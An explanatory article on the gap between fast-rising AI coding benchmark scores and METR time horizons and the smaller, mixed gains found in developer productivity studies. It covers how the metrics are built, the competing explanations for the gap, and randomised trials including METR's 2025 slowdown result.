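# Why AI benchmark scores have risen faster than measured productivity

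## What benchmarks measure and what productivity studies measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Productivity studies measure how AI changes the time people take to do a given amount of work, or the output or value they get from it. Benchmark scores rise steeply from year to year, while studies of people at work have found effects that are smaller, mixed or hard to detect. Most of the evidence of both kinds comes from software development, and it may not apply to other work.

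The mismatch was easiest to see in 2025. In February, the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports and requests in open-source software projects. By the end of the year, the best models solved around 80%. A tool that can fix more than half of such bugs by itself should save developers time. Yet in a randomised trial run early that year by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI. They worked mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the result is not a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers' productivity in late 2026. But better models have not settled the question of how much anyone can infer about usefulness from a benchmark score.

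### How a coding benchmark produces a score

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench in 2023 from the public records of 12 Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. The project later resolved that issue by merging a pull request, which means accepting a proposed change into its code. An AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before that fix, and must produce its own change. It does not see the tests used to judge that change.

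Those tests make up the automated grader, which marks each answer right or wrong. Some of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the change broke something else. An issue counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The score is the share of issues solved. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that OpenAI had professional developers check for clear descriptions and fair tests, so a score of 50% on it means 250 issues solved.

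No person reads the code at any point. A change can pass every test and still violate the project's style or leave its documentation out of date. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) would decline to merge roughly half of the test-passing changes by recent agents.

The percentage also depends on which issues are on the list. If 200 of the 500 were easy and the other 300 were about equally hard, a model could stay at 40% for a year and then rise sharply within months, even if it was improving at a constant rate. Scores at the ends of the scale are even less informative. A bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Models also reach the top of most benchmarks too quickly for the scores to show a long-run trend.

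### How a time horizon is built

One way round this is to measure what a model can do by how long the same work takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at METR, proposed such a measure, called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

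They started with 170 automatically scored tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took from a minute to around 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A task of about an hour might be to write a script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer has to work out the rules from examples. People with relevant expertise then attempted most of the tasks, making over 800 timed attempts that totaled 2,529 hours. For most tasks, they used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length.

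AI systems attempted the same tasks, several times each. The last step is to fit a curve, separately for each system, that relates its success rate to task length. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

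Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Its predicted success rate falls gradually with task length, from 77% on a half-hour task to 23% on an eight-hour one. The choice of percentage matters a good deal in public summaries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 that coding agents could "reliably" complete tasks of about half an hour, at a time when METR's 50% horizons for leading models already exceeded two hours.

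The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often need less time, so a task rated at two hours would probably take that employee less than two hours.

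### Three measures of productivity

Productivity studies measure the time a task takes, the amount of output, or the finished products that people end up using, and none of these measures can substitute for another.

Productivity studies usually report AI's effect on time as the change in completion time, which is time with AI divided by time without it, minus one. A negative figure means AI saved time. The same calculation can compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older one achieved in eight, a change of −45%, or a speed-up of 1.8 times.

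Time per task was a natural measure when developers did one task at a time. Many now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any study that times each task, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. For example, three two-hour tasks take a developer six hours when done one after another. If the developer runs three agents side by side, each task might take three hours because the developer's attention is split, but all three are ready after three hours. Output per hour has then doubled, even though time per task has risen by 50%.

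Output measures count pull requests merged, lines of code, or issues closed. They handle parallel work well, but they are easy to inflate, since a developer can split one change into three. They also rise because, when code takes less effort to write, people make changes that previously weren't worth it, which lowers the value of the average change. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR used that figure and standard economic assumptions to argue only that coding agents had more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

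Finished products, counted by releases, downloads, users or sales, come closest to what people want from software. They are also the furthest removed from the AI system, so many other causes affect them. Merged code can double without an increase in releases if new versions wait for testing or approval, and even a doubling of releases may not increase use if there is little demand for the new products. Product counts can also include gains that timing studies miss. Someone who cannot program may use an agent to build and publish a small tool, which counts as a new product, but a timing study would record no saving because there is no time without AI to compare against.

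### Level gap and trend gap

A benchmark score is the share of a list of tasks that a model gets right. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. A percentage of time saved compares how long people take with and without AI. These measures can't be converted into one another, so it is hard to say whether benchmarks have outpaced productivity. If a model family's score rises from 40% to 80% over a year while the time it saves developers rises from 10% to 20%, both have doubled, and by that measure neither has outpaced the other. In percentage points, however, the score gained four times as much. Expressed as a speed-up, the time saving went from 1.11 times to 1.25 times, which is far less than a doubling.

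Time horizons have the same problem. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2, which could do tasks that take humans about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take them about three hours. It described the later tasks as 5,400 times "harder", but that is the ratio of how long the tasks take humans, which may not match the ratio of their difficulty. Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

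Before comparing a benchmark result with a study of real work, someone has to turn the result into a prediction about real work, in the same unit the study uses. A level gap exists when, at a given date, the usefulness predicted from the benchmark is greater than the usefulness measured in real work. A trend gap exists when benchmark results rise faster than usefulness in real work. In the invented figures below, benchmark results and usefulness in real work are both given as the length of task that a model completes half the time, and "faster" means by a larger multiple.

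| | At the start | A year later | Benchmark ÷ real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on benchmark tasks | 1 hour | 8 hours | |
| Horizon on real work, level gap only | 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 10, then 10 |
| Horizon on real work, level gap and trend gap | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 10, then 40 |

With only a level gap, the benchmark overstates usefulness tenfold throughout, but its rate of improvement is accurate. Real work then lags the benchmark by around 13 months, because the benchmark horizon in the example doubles every four months and a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. With a trend gap, the delay keeps growing, and a forecast from the benchmark gets worse every year. The two cases look identical in a study done on a single date.

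Kwa and colleagues found a small example of the first pattern in their own data. Models did worse on messier tasks, which more closely resemble untidy real work, but improved on them at a similar rate. The trend in the benchmark results is also more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down, if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. The check could not account for the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

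That robustness also depends on keeping the set of tasks fixed. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, probably because the new tasks covered a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Where benchmarks stood in November 2026

In the 2025 paper, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses a suite with much longer tasks. According to the headline figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length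 is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Time horizons were hard to measure partly because models could already complete most of the tasks in METR's old suite. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model's horizon is near a suite's upper limit, a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to seven hours and 11 minutes. When he instead altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, and the horizon fell from the original 12 hours to nine even though the model's results had strictly improved.

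Longer tasks relieve that problem, but paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. Barry found that 80% of such estimates in the older suite fell within a factor of four of the true length, and that the tasks with the longest listed times were probably shorter than listed. A "working week" in the new figures therefore has a wide margin of error, likely wider than that of the 50-minute figure from 2025.

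Automated graders cannot mark some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge them. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. But the update contains few tasks of this kind, and a rating like "borderline" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

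## The competing explanations and what each predicts

In March 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do hour-long tasks about half the time. That July it published its developer trial, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models developers used. METR offered three ways to reconcile the results. The trial might understate what AI could do, because its method was flawed or its setting was unusually hard for AI. Benchmarks and users' anecdotes might overstate what AI could do. Or each kind of evidence might be roughly right about the work it covered.

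In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) listed 21 factors that could have slowed down the developers in their trial. They judged five likely to have contributed: over-optimism about AI, close familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the developers had and the AI lacked. They rated ten as unclear, including poor use of the tools, and six as unlikely, including the use of outdated models. The trial, with 16 developers and 246 tasks, was too small to test each factor separately, and they called this part of their analysis speculative.

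Joel Becker, one of the two lead authors, returned to the slowdown in a talk later that year, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025). It had puzzled him because developers were free not to use AI, and an optional tool should at worst make no difference. Most of the explanations below can account for a small gain or none. A slowdown also requires people to misjudge when AI is worth using, so the list includes over-optimism. Developers who expect AI to help may keep using it on tasks where it slows them down.

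Later comparisons also pair results from different dates. The abstract of Becker's Stanford seminar *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (2026) contrasts the same trial with agents that complete multi-hour tasks about half the time, but the trial's developers had used models from a year earlier. Because trials take much longer to run than benchmarks, comparing the latest result of each will show a mismatch whenever AI is improving, even if the benchmarks are perfectly accurate.

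### Benchmarks test something easier

A benchmark task has to make sense to someone who has never seen the project, so it comes with the information needed to finish it, which real tasks often lack. The research group Epoch AI asked in 2025 why AI hadn't taken over email, since most emails take far less than an hour to write. A model can write a plausible reply to a job offer, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free. In software, a project's maintainer already has this context. She may know the solution before she starts, and then explaining the task to an AI can take longer than typing the answer.

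Context can also get lost between tasks. In Becker's example, AI does task A faster than a person but can't do task B, and task B requires knowing how A works. A person who delegates A has to work out what the AI did before starting B, so doing both by hand may be quicker.

Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Goals are vague, conditions change partway through, and no automatic check shows when the work is finished. In Becker's workshop *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (2025), one participant recalled about 5,000 tables at LinkedIn with "impressions" in their names. AI can easily write a query that counts page impressions, but an analyst has to know which table to trust. People can find the right data and split the job into clear pieces before delegating it, but then they have done much of the work themselves.

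Even a clear task can have implicit requirements that the grader doesn't check, such as documentation and tests for the new code, and the person using the AI has to supply these. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that such requirements partly explain the slowdown, after an agent passed the tests on 38% of 18 issues but produced nothing that reviewers considered ready to merge.

Reliability also matters because many jobs need success rates of 95% or more, while the usual time horizon measures the length of tasks a model completes with 50% success. Epoch AI extrapolated the fitted curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and got a 99% horizon of under a minute. The method is naive, but any sensible estimate would be far below an hour.

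Finally, models may do well on benchmarks because they have seen the tasks, or many similar ones, in training. A leaked answer raises the score on that task without making the model better at anything else. Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot* argues that published task descriptions let developers train models on such tasks, so a model could improve faster on METR's suite than on other work without seeing any answers. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa explains why this is difficult to avoid. AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so to build an automatically gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

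All of this predicts a level gap. There is also a trend gap if AI improves more slowly at the harder kind of work. Becker starts by assuming that AI improves at similar rates on different kinds of work from different starting points, though he considers the evidence weak. Kwa's note puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which could be a large level gap with no trend gap. METR likewise thought that documentation and code quality could be improving as fast as the core code while lagging behind it. But if recent progress comes mostly from training on work that programs can grade, AI should improve more slowly at everything else, which would create a trend gap unless AI judges can learn to grade the rest. Some level gap still exists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including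 the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

### Studies measure too little

The productivity studies may instead be at fault. People who are new to a tool spend time experimenting with it, so their output may fall before it rises, a pattern known as a J-curve. A participant in Becker's workshop had seen one in data from Meta. Becker accepts that J-curves occur but doubts they explain much of the gap between the time savings people expected and the slowdown METR measured. He had watched many of the screen recordings and thought the developers' prompting was reasonable, sometimes better than his own.

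The tools may also contribute to the gap. METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting the best performance out of a model on its benchmark. Cursor, the code editor most developers used in the trial, may have got less out of the same model. If so, the benchmark accurately measured what the model could do but overstated what developers could get from any product on sale that spring.

Studies can also involve the wrong people or the wrong tasks. The developers in METR's trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and those projects were unusually large and strict. Someone starting a small project, or working with unfamiliar code, might save a lot of time with the same AI. The follow-up that METR began in August 2025 had a different problem. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that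 between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Trials understate the benefit of AI when people refuse to take part or hold back some of their tasks. This selection effect grows as AI gets better, because more people refuse and they hold back more tasks. A series of such trials could therefore show measured gains lagging behind benchmark scores even if AI's usefulness was rising exactly as fast as the benchmarks predicted.

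### Gains are real but do not reach output

AI may save people time without much effect on what they produce. Writing code is one stage of making software, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) summarises a study in which developers wrote much more code, but their software releases increased by less. If code review is the bottleneck, faster coding lengthens the queue for review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cite longer reviews and more requests for changes as signs of a review bottleneck at 718 firms.

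Habits can have a similar effect. Someone who learned in 2025 which jobs an AI could handle may still be giving it only those jobs in late 2026. A new model scores higher mostly because it can do tasks that the old model failed, and this person never delegates such tasks. The new model would then make little difference in everyday use, even though it helps when someone else sets the task, as it did in METR's experiment with a fixed research task.

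People may also spend the time they save on work that isn't worth much. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three measures of the gain from AI: the time saved on the tasks people did before AI, the time saved on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of what they produce. If people allocate their time well, the gain in value lies between the other two.

METR's more extreme example shows how much these can differ. A developer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take one hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour.

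- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, a gain of 67%.
- The developer now completes four documents and four pull requests a day, which would once have taken 24 hours. By that measure the gain is 200%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by 124%.

All three figures describe the same AI and the same developer. The largest comes from a survey question about how long today's tasks would have taken without AI. Those tasks can include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

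### Predictions and refutations

For each explanation, the table lists a prediction that could prove false. "Level" and "trend" refer to the gap that would exist if that explanation were true.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would refute it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context: the person knows things the AI doesn't | AI saves newcomers to a project a larger share of their time than its maintainers | Maintainers save as large a share | Level |
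| Messiness: real tasks are vague and changeable | AI succeeds less often on messy tasks than on tidy ones that take people equally long | Equal success rates | Level; also trend if messy work improves more slowly |
| Implicit requirements: tests cover only part of the standard | Maintainers reject test-passing changes from AI more often than those from people | Equal rejection rates | Level; also trend if the AI rejection rate rises |
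| Low reliability: people have to check everything | Savings stay small where AI often fails and checking is slow | Large savings on such work | Level, until people can stop checking |
| Leaked tasks: the model has seen the answers | Scores drop on new, unpublished tasks of equal difficulty | Equal scores | Level |
| Over-practised tasks: training concentrates on benchmark-like work | Models improve faster on benchmark-like tasks than on other work | Equal rates of improvement | Trend |
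| Inexperienced users: learning takes time | The same people save more time with the same model after months of practice | No change after a period fixed in advance | Level, temporarily |
| Immature tools: the product gets less out of the model | The same model saves more time in a better tool | No difference between tools | Level, temporarily |
| Unrepresentative people and tasks: those who gain most stay out | Savings are larger when a study includes them | Equal savings | Neither |
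| Bottlenecks: another stage limits output | Work piles up at a named stage, and output rises when that stage speeds up | Output rises in step with code | Trend in output, none in time per task |
| Old habits: people delegate what older models could do | Losing access to a new model barely affects output | Output drops sharply | Trend |
| Low-value extra work: people do things because they are cheap | AI saves a larger share of time on the tasks people choose now than on their old ones | Equal shares | Trend in value |

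Missing context, messiness, implicit requirements and low reliability all predict that, in an ordinary study, AI will do worse on real work than on a benchmark at the same date. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. For example, writing a project's standards into the prompt should help a lot if implicit requirements are the problem, but it won't supply missing context, such as why the maintainers abandoned a similar feature three years ago.

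Bottlenecks and low-value extra work both predict more code without many more finished products. With a bottleneck, the extra code waits in a queue, while low-value code may be released without delay but find no users. Old habits and inexperience both predict that a new model will disappoint at first. Practice with the old model should overcome inexperience, but it could strengthen old habits. When a person saves more time this year than last, the cause could be a better model, a better tool or more practice. Researchers can separate these causes only by holding two of them fixed.

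Some explanations are too vague to test as people usually state them. People can use "real work is messy" to excuse any failure if they decide afterwards what counts as messy. Kwa and colleagues avoided this by counting 16 defined features, such as a changing environment. "People need time to learn" is also untestable unless it specifies how much time, because any disappointing study can be dismissed as too early. The workshop participant who described Meta's J-curve couldn't remember whether it had lasted three months or six.

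The bottleneck explanation is often just as vague, but Kwa used a version that can be tested. If developers spend half their time coding and half on other work that every piece of code needs, making coding instant would at most double their output, because they could then spend all their time on the other work. Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold, so either a strict bottleneck of that size doesn't exist there, or much of the extra code isn't useful, which is a different explanation.

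### When an AI that often succeeds still costs time

A simple formula makes it easier to see how these explanations interact. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work cost p minutes in total. The AI succeeds with probability q, and when it fails, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is:

p + (1 − q)T

If a task takes T minutes by hand, and trying AI first takes p minutes and succeeds with probability q, then AI saves time on average only when p is less than qT, because the worker has to do the task by hand after a failure. With T = 60 and p = 36, AI has to succeed more than 60% of the time. At q = 0.5 the task takes 66 minutes on average, 10% longer than by hand. At q = 0.8 it takes 48 minutes, a saving of 20%.

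Suppose the 0.8 comes from an automated grader, and maintainers would accept only half of the work that passes, which is roughly what METR found for SWE-bench Verified. Then q is 0.4, and the task takes 72 minutes. A developer who trusted the score would expect to save 12 minutes but would lose 12. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when their tasks had taken 19% longer. The example shows how someone could choose an optional tool and end up slower, but its numbers are invented, so the resemblance isn't evidence that automated graders caused the trial's result.

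Halving q is a harsh assumption, though, because it treats every unacceptable change as worthless. METR's reviewers roughly estimated, from very few changes, that fixing work that had passed the tests would take about a third as long as the original task had taken. If 40% of attempts are acceptable, 40% need 20 minutes of repairs and 20% fail outright, the expected time is 36 + 8 + 12 = 56 minutes, which saves the developer 7%. The same rejection rate can therefore occur with a small gain or a substantial loss.

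The saving is smaller still as a share of the working week. If tasks of this kind fill 40% of the week, a 20% saving on each of them is 8% of the week, or a little over three hours out of 40. Even an AI that never failed would save only 16% of the week, because each task would still take 36 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. A benchmark score of 80% can therefore be accurate even when the AI saves only 8% of the week.

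The best way to save more is to reduce p, and that may happen suddenly. Becker guessed that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers would accept its work without much checking. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose 24 of the 36 minutes are spent on checking, and each unchecked failure takes five hours to fix.

| Success rate (q) | Minutes with checking | Minutes without checking |
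|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 162 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.98 | 37 | 18 |

A sensible developer checks everything below 90% and stops checking above it, so the next eight percentage points save more time than the previous 30. In this example, usefulness first lags behind the benchmark and then overtakes it, so a trend gap measured over a couple of years could close quickly or even reverse. The switch comes later where an undetected failure wastes far more than five hours, and it may have happened already where good tests exist and checking takes almost no time.

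### Turning a time horizon into a speed-up

A time horizon seems to give the missing success rate, q. On the success curve described earlier, with a slope β of 0.86, horizons of one, two, four and eight hours give success rates on a one-hour task of about 50%, 64%, 77% and 86%. With p still at 36 minutes, the expected times are 66, 57, 50 and 45 minutes. An eightfold increase in the horizon therefore takes the developer from losing 10% of her time to saving 26%. Unless p also falls, a longer horizon can't bring the expected time below 36 minutes.

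Each number in that calculation is doubtful. Horizons are based on newcomers' times. If a maintainer needs one hour for something that takes a newcomer two, a model with a two-hour horizon has a q of 0.5 on her task, so she loses time with AI even though the simple calculation showed a saving. The value of p is also unlikely to stay fixed. METR warns in its note that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each take a person longer to sort out.

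Kwa writes that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate, but METR's benchmark can't measure success rates that high. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

According to the note, a real conversion would require knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they do a task of a given length with a model of a given horizon. Benchmark results don't include this information, though logs from coding tools or screen recordings could provide it. Becker and colleagues collected such data in their trial, labelling 143 hours of recordings by activity in steps of about ten seconds. But the data covered 16 developers and one generation of models,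 which isn't enough to work out how p changes as horizons grow.

Agent transcripts are a less expensive way to estimate time savings. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff had actually spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, a wide range for seven people at one organisation. They apply only to tasks the staff chose to do with an agent, including any they would never have done by hand. METR treats the method as a way to find an upper bound.

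The only direct conversion from horizon to speed-up is a rough guess. In March 2026, METR (2026) described an exercise in which its researchers pretended to have AI with a horizon of about 200 hours, 17 times that of the models they actually had. Most of them guessed that they would work three to five times as fast as they did with those models. Taking the low end, Kwa calculated that speed-up would grow roughly as the time horizon to the power of 0.39. He put little weight on the figure because his colleagues may have overestimated how much they would get done. If the figure were right, a tenfold longer horizon would make people about 2.5 times as fast, and a study that found speed-ups growing that much more slowly than horizons would not be evidence of a trend gap.

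## Randomised trials of work with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which participants may use AI, or which tasks participants may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike in every other way, so a difference in speed is probably due to AI. Three trials that began before METR's found that AI helped, but none timed people on their own work.

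### Three trials that found gains

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in spring 2022 to write the same toy web server, a small program that reads a request and returns the right file or an error. They gave 45 of the programmers, picked at random, access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

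The task resembled a benchmark. It was short and self-contained, and the programmers could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. They earned between $20 and $160, with more for finishing sooner, and nobody examined the quality of the code. Becker and colleagues add that the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which make Copilot. The trial is good evidence that even the tools of 2022 saved time on benchmark-like work, but it is weak evidence about their effect on other kinds of work.

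Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to add a logging service by editing ten files, 474 lines in all, with the company's own tools. Those with three AI features switched on took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority, coding hours and previous use of AI, the researchers put the time saving at about 21%, with an interval from a 40% saving to a 3% loss. The researchers still chose the task, and it still ended when the code passed the tests. The code was also new to all the engineers, so none had the advantage that maintainers have in their own projects.

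*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which offered Copilot to randomly selected developers or teams in 2022 and 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week (standard error 10.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

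A count of pull requests does not show how large or useful each one was. Cui and colleagues had only indirect signs of quality, and these were mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, while at Accenture the code compiled successfully less often. The 26% gain applies only to people who took up Copilot because their company offered it, and only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft had signed up after two weeks. In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues estimate that the offer raised pull requests by about 5% at Microsoft and Accenture across everyone who received it, whether or not they accepted. That estimate is compatible with no effect. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs. That experiment produced a very noisy estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

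### METR's trial in early 2025

METR's first trial used newer models and the developers' own work. The 16 developers had each made about 1,500 changes to their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues asked them to list the bug fixes and new features they planned, and to break anything large into pieces of two hours or less. For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. This order matters because developers who already knew the result of the flip could have defined the task differently.

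When AI was allowed, as decided by a coin flip, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the work for the project's normal review, and reported how long it took, including time spent on any changes reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A simple comparison of the averages shows 34% more time with AI, but that is too high, because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast 116 minutes by hand for those tasks and 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

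log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

In the regression, T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and β is the coefficient on AI. The estimated change in completion time from allowing AI, e^β − 1, was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they estimated that it had saved 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, even though METR offered them money for accuracy. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, a 20% saving would have cut the time to 96 minutes, but AI raised it to about 143.

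On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports, so the result didn't depend on trusting their timekeeping. The slowdown also remained under extreme assumptions about the few tasks still waiting for review. When Becker and colleagues added an hour to those tasks in one group and nothing in the other, the estimate moved only to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

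A harder objection is that tasks may affect one another. The standard analysis assumes that the time a task takes depends only on whether that task allowed AI. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that this fails in METR's trial. Each developer did both kinds of task, and something learned while fixing one bug by hand might speed up the next one with AI. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip. If they did the no-AI tasks while fresh and left the others for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at +2%, so correcting even a small bias in that direction could make the slowdown indistinguishable from zero.

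### Believed and measured speed

The evidence that developers misjudged their own speed is stronger. Even the end of the interval most favourable to AI, a 2% loss, is far from the 20% saving they reported. METR (2025) made the same point in an August 2025 post about how it presents its research, and added that the gap between perceived and measured speed is more likely to appear in other settings than the 19% slowdown.

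The freelancers who wrote the web server, by contrast, underestimated AI's benefit, putting their gain at 35% when the measured gain was 56%. Peng and colleagues got the same average estimate from people who had used Copilot and people who had only watched a one-minute demonstration of it. The estimates of METR's developers also changed little, from 24% before the work to 20% after it. In both trials, people may have been reporting what they expected from the tool more than what had happened, because they did each task only once and couldn't compare their times with and without AI.

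The developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped, but they were better at comparing tasks with each other. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and they had some idea which tasks suited AI. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers expected to save at least a third of the time.

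Lower effort might explain part of the mistake. Some developers said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. A person could reasonably accept a slower tool that is less tiring, but a study of completion times would measure only the lost time. Other developers noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues considered it unclear whether this explanation holds.

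### What the recordings showed

After discarding broken or doubtful recordings, Becker and colleagues had labels for 84 hours of work on 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. Instead, they spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they were idle slightly more. One developer said he went on Twitter while the AI was working.

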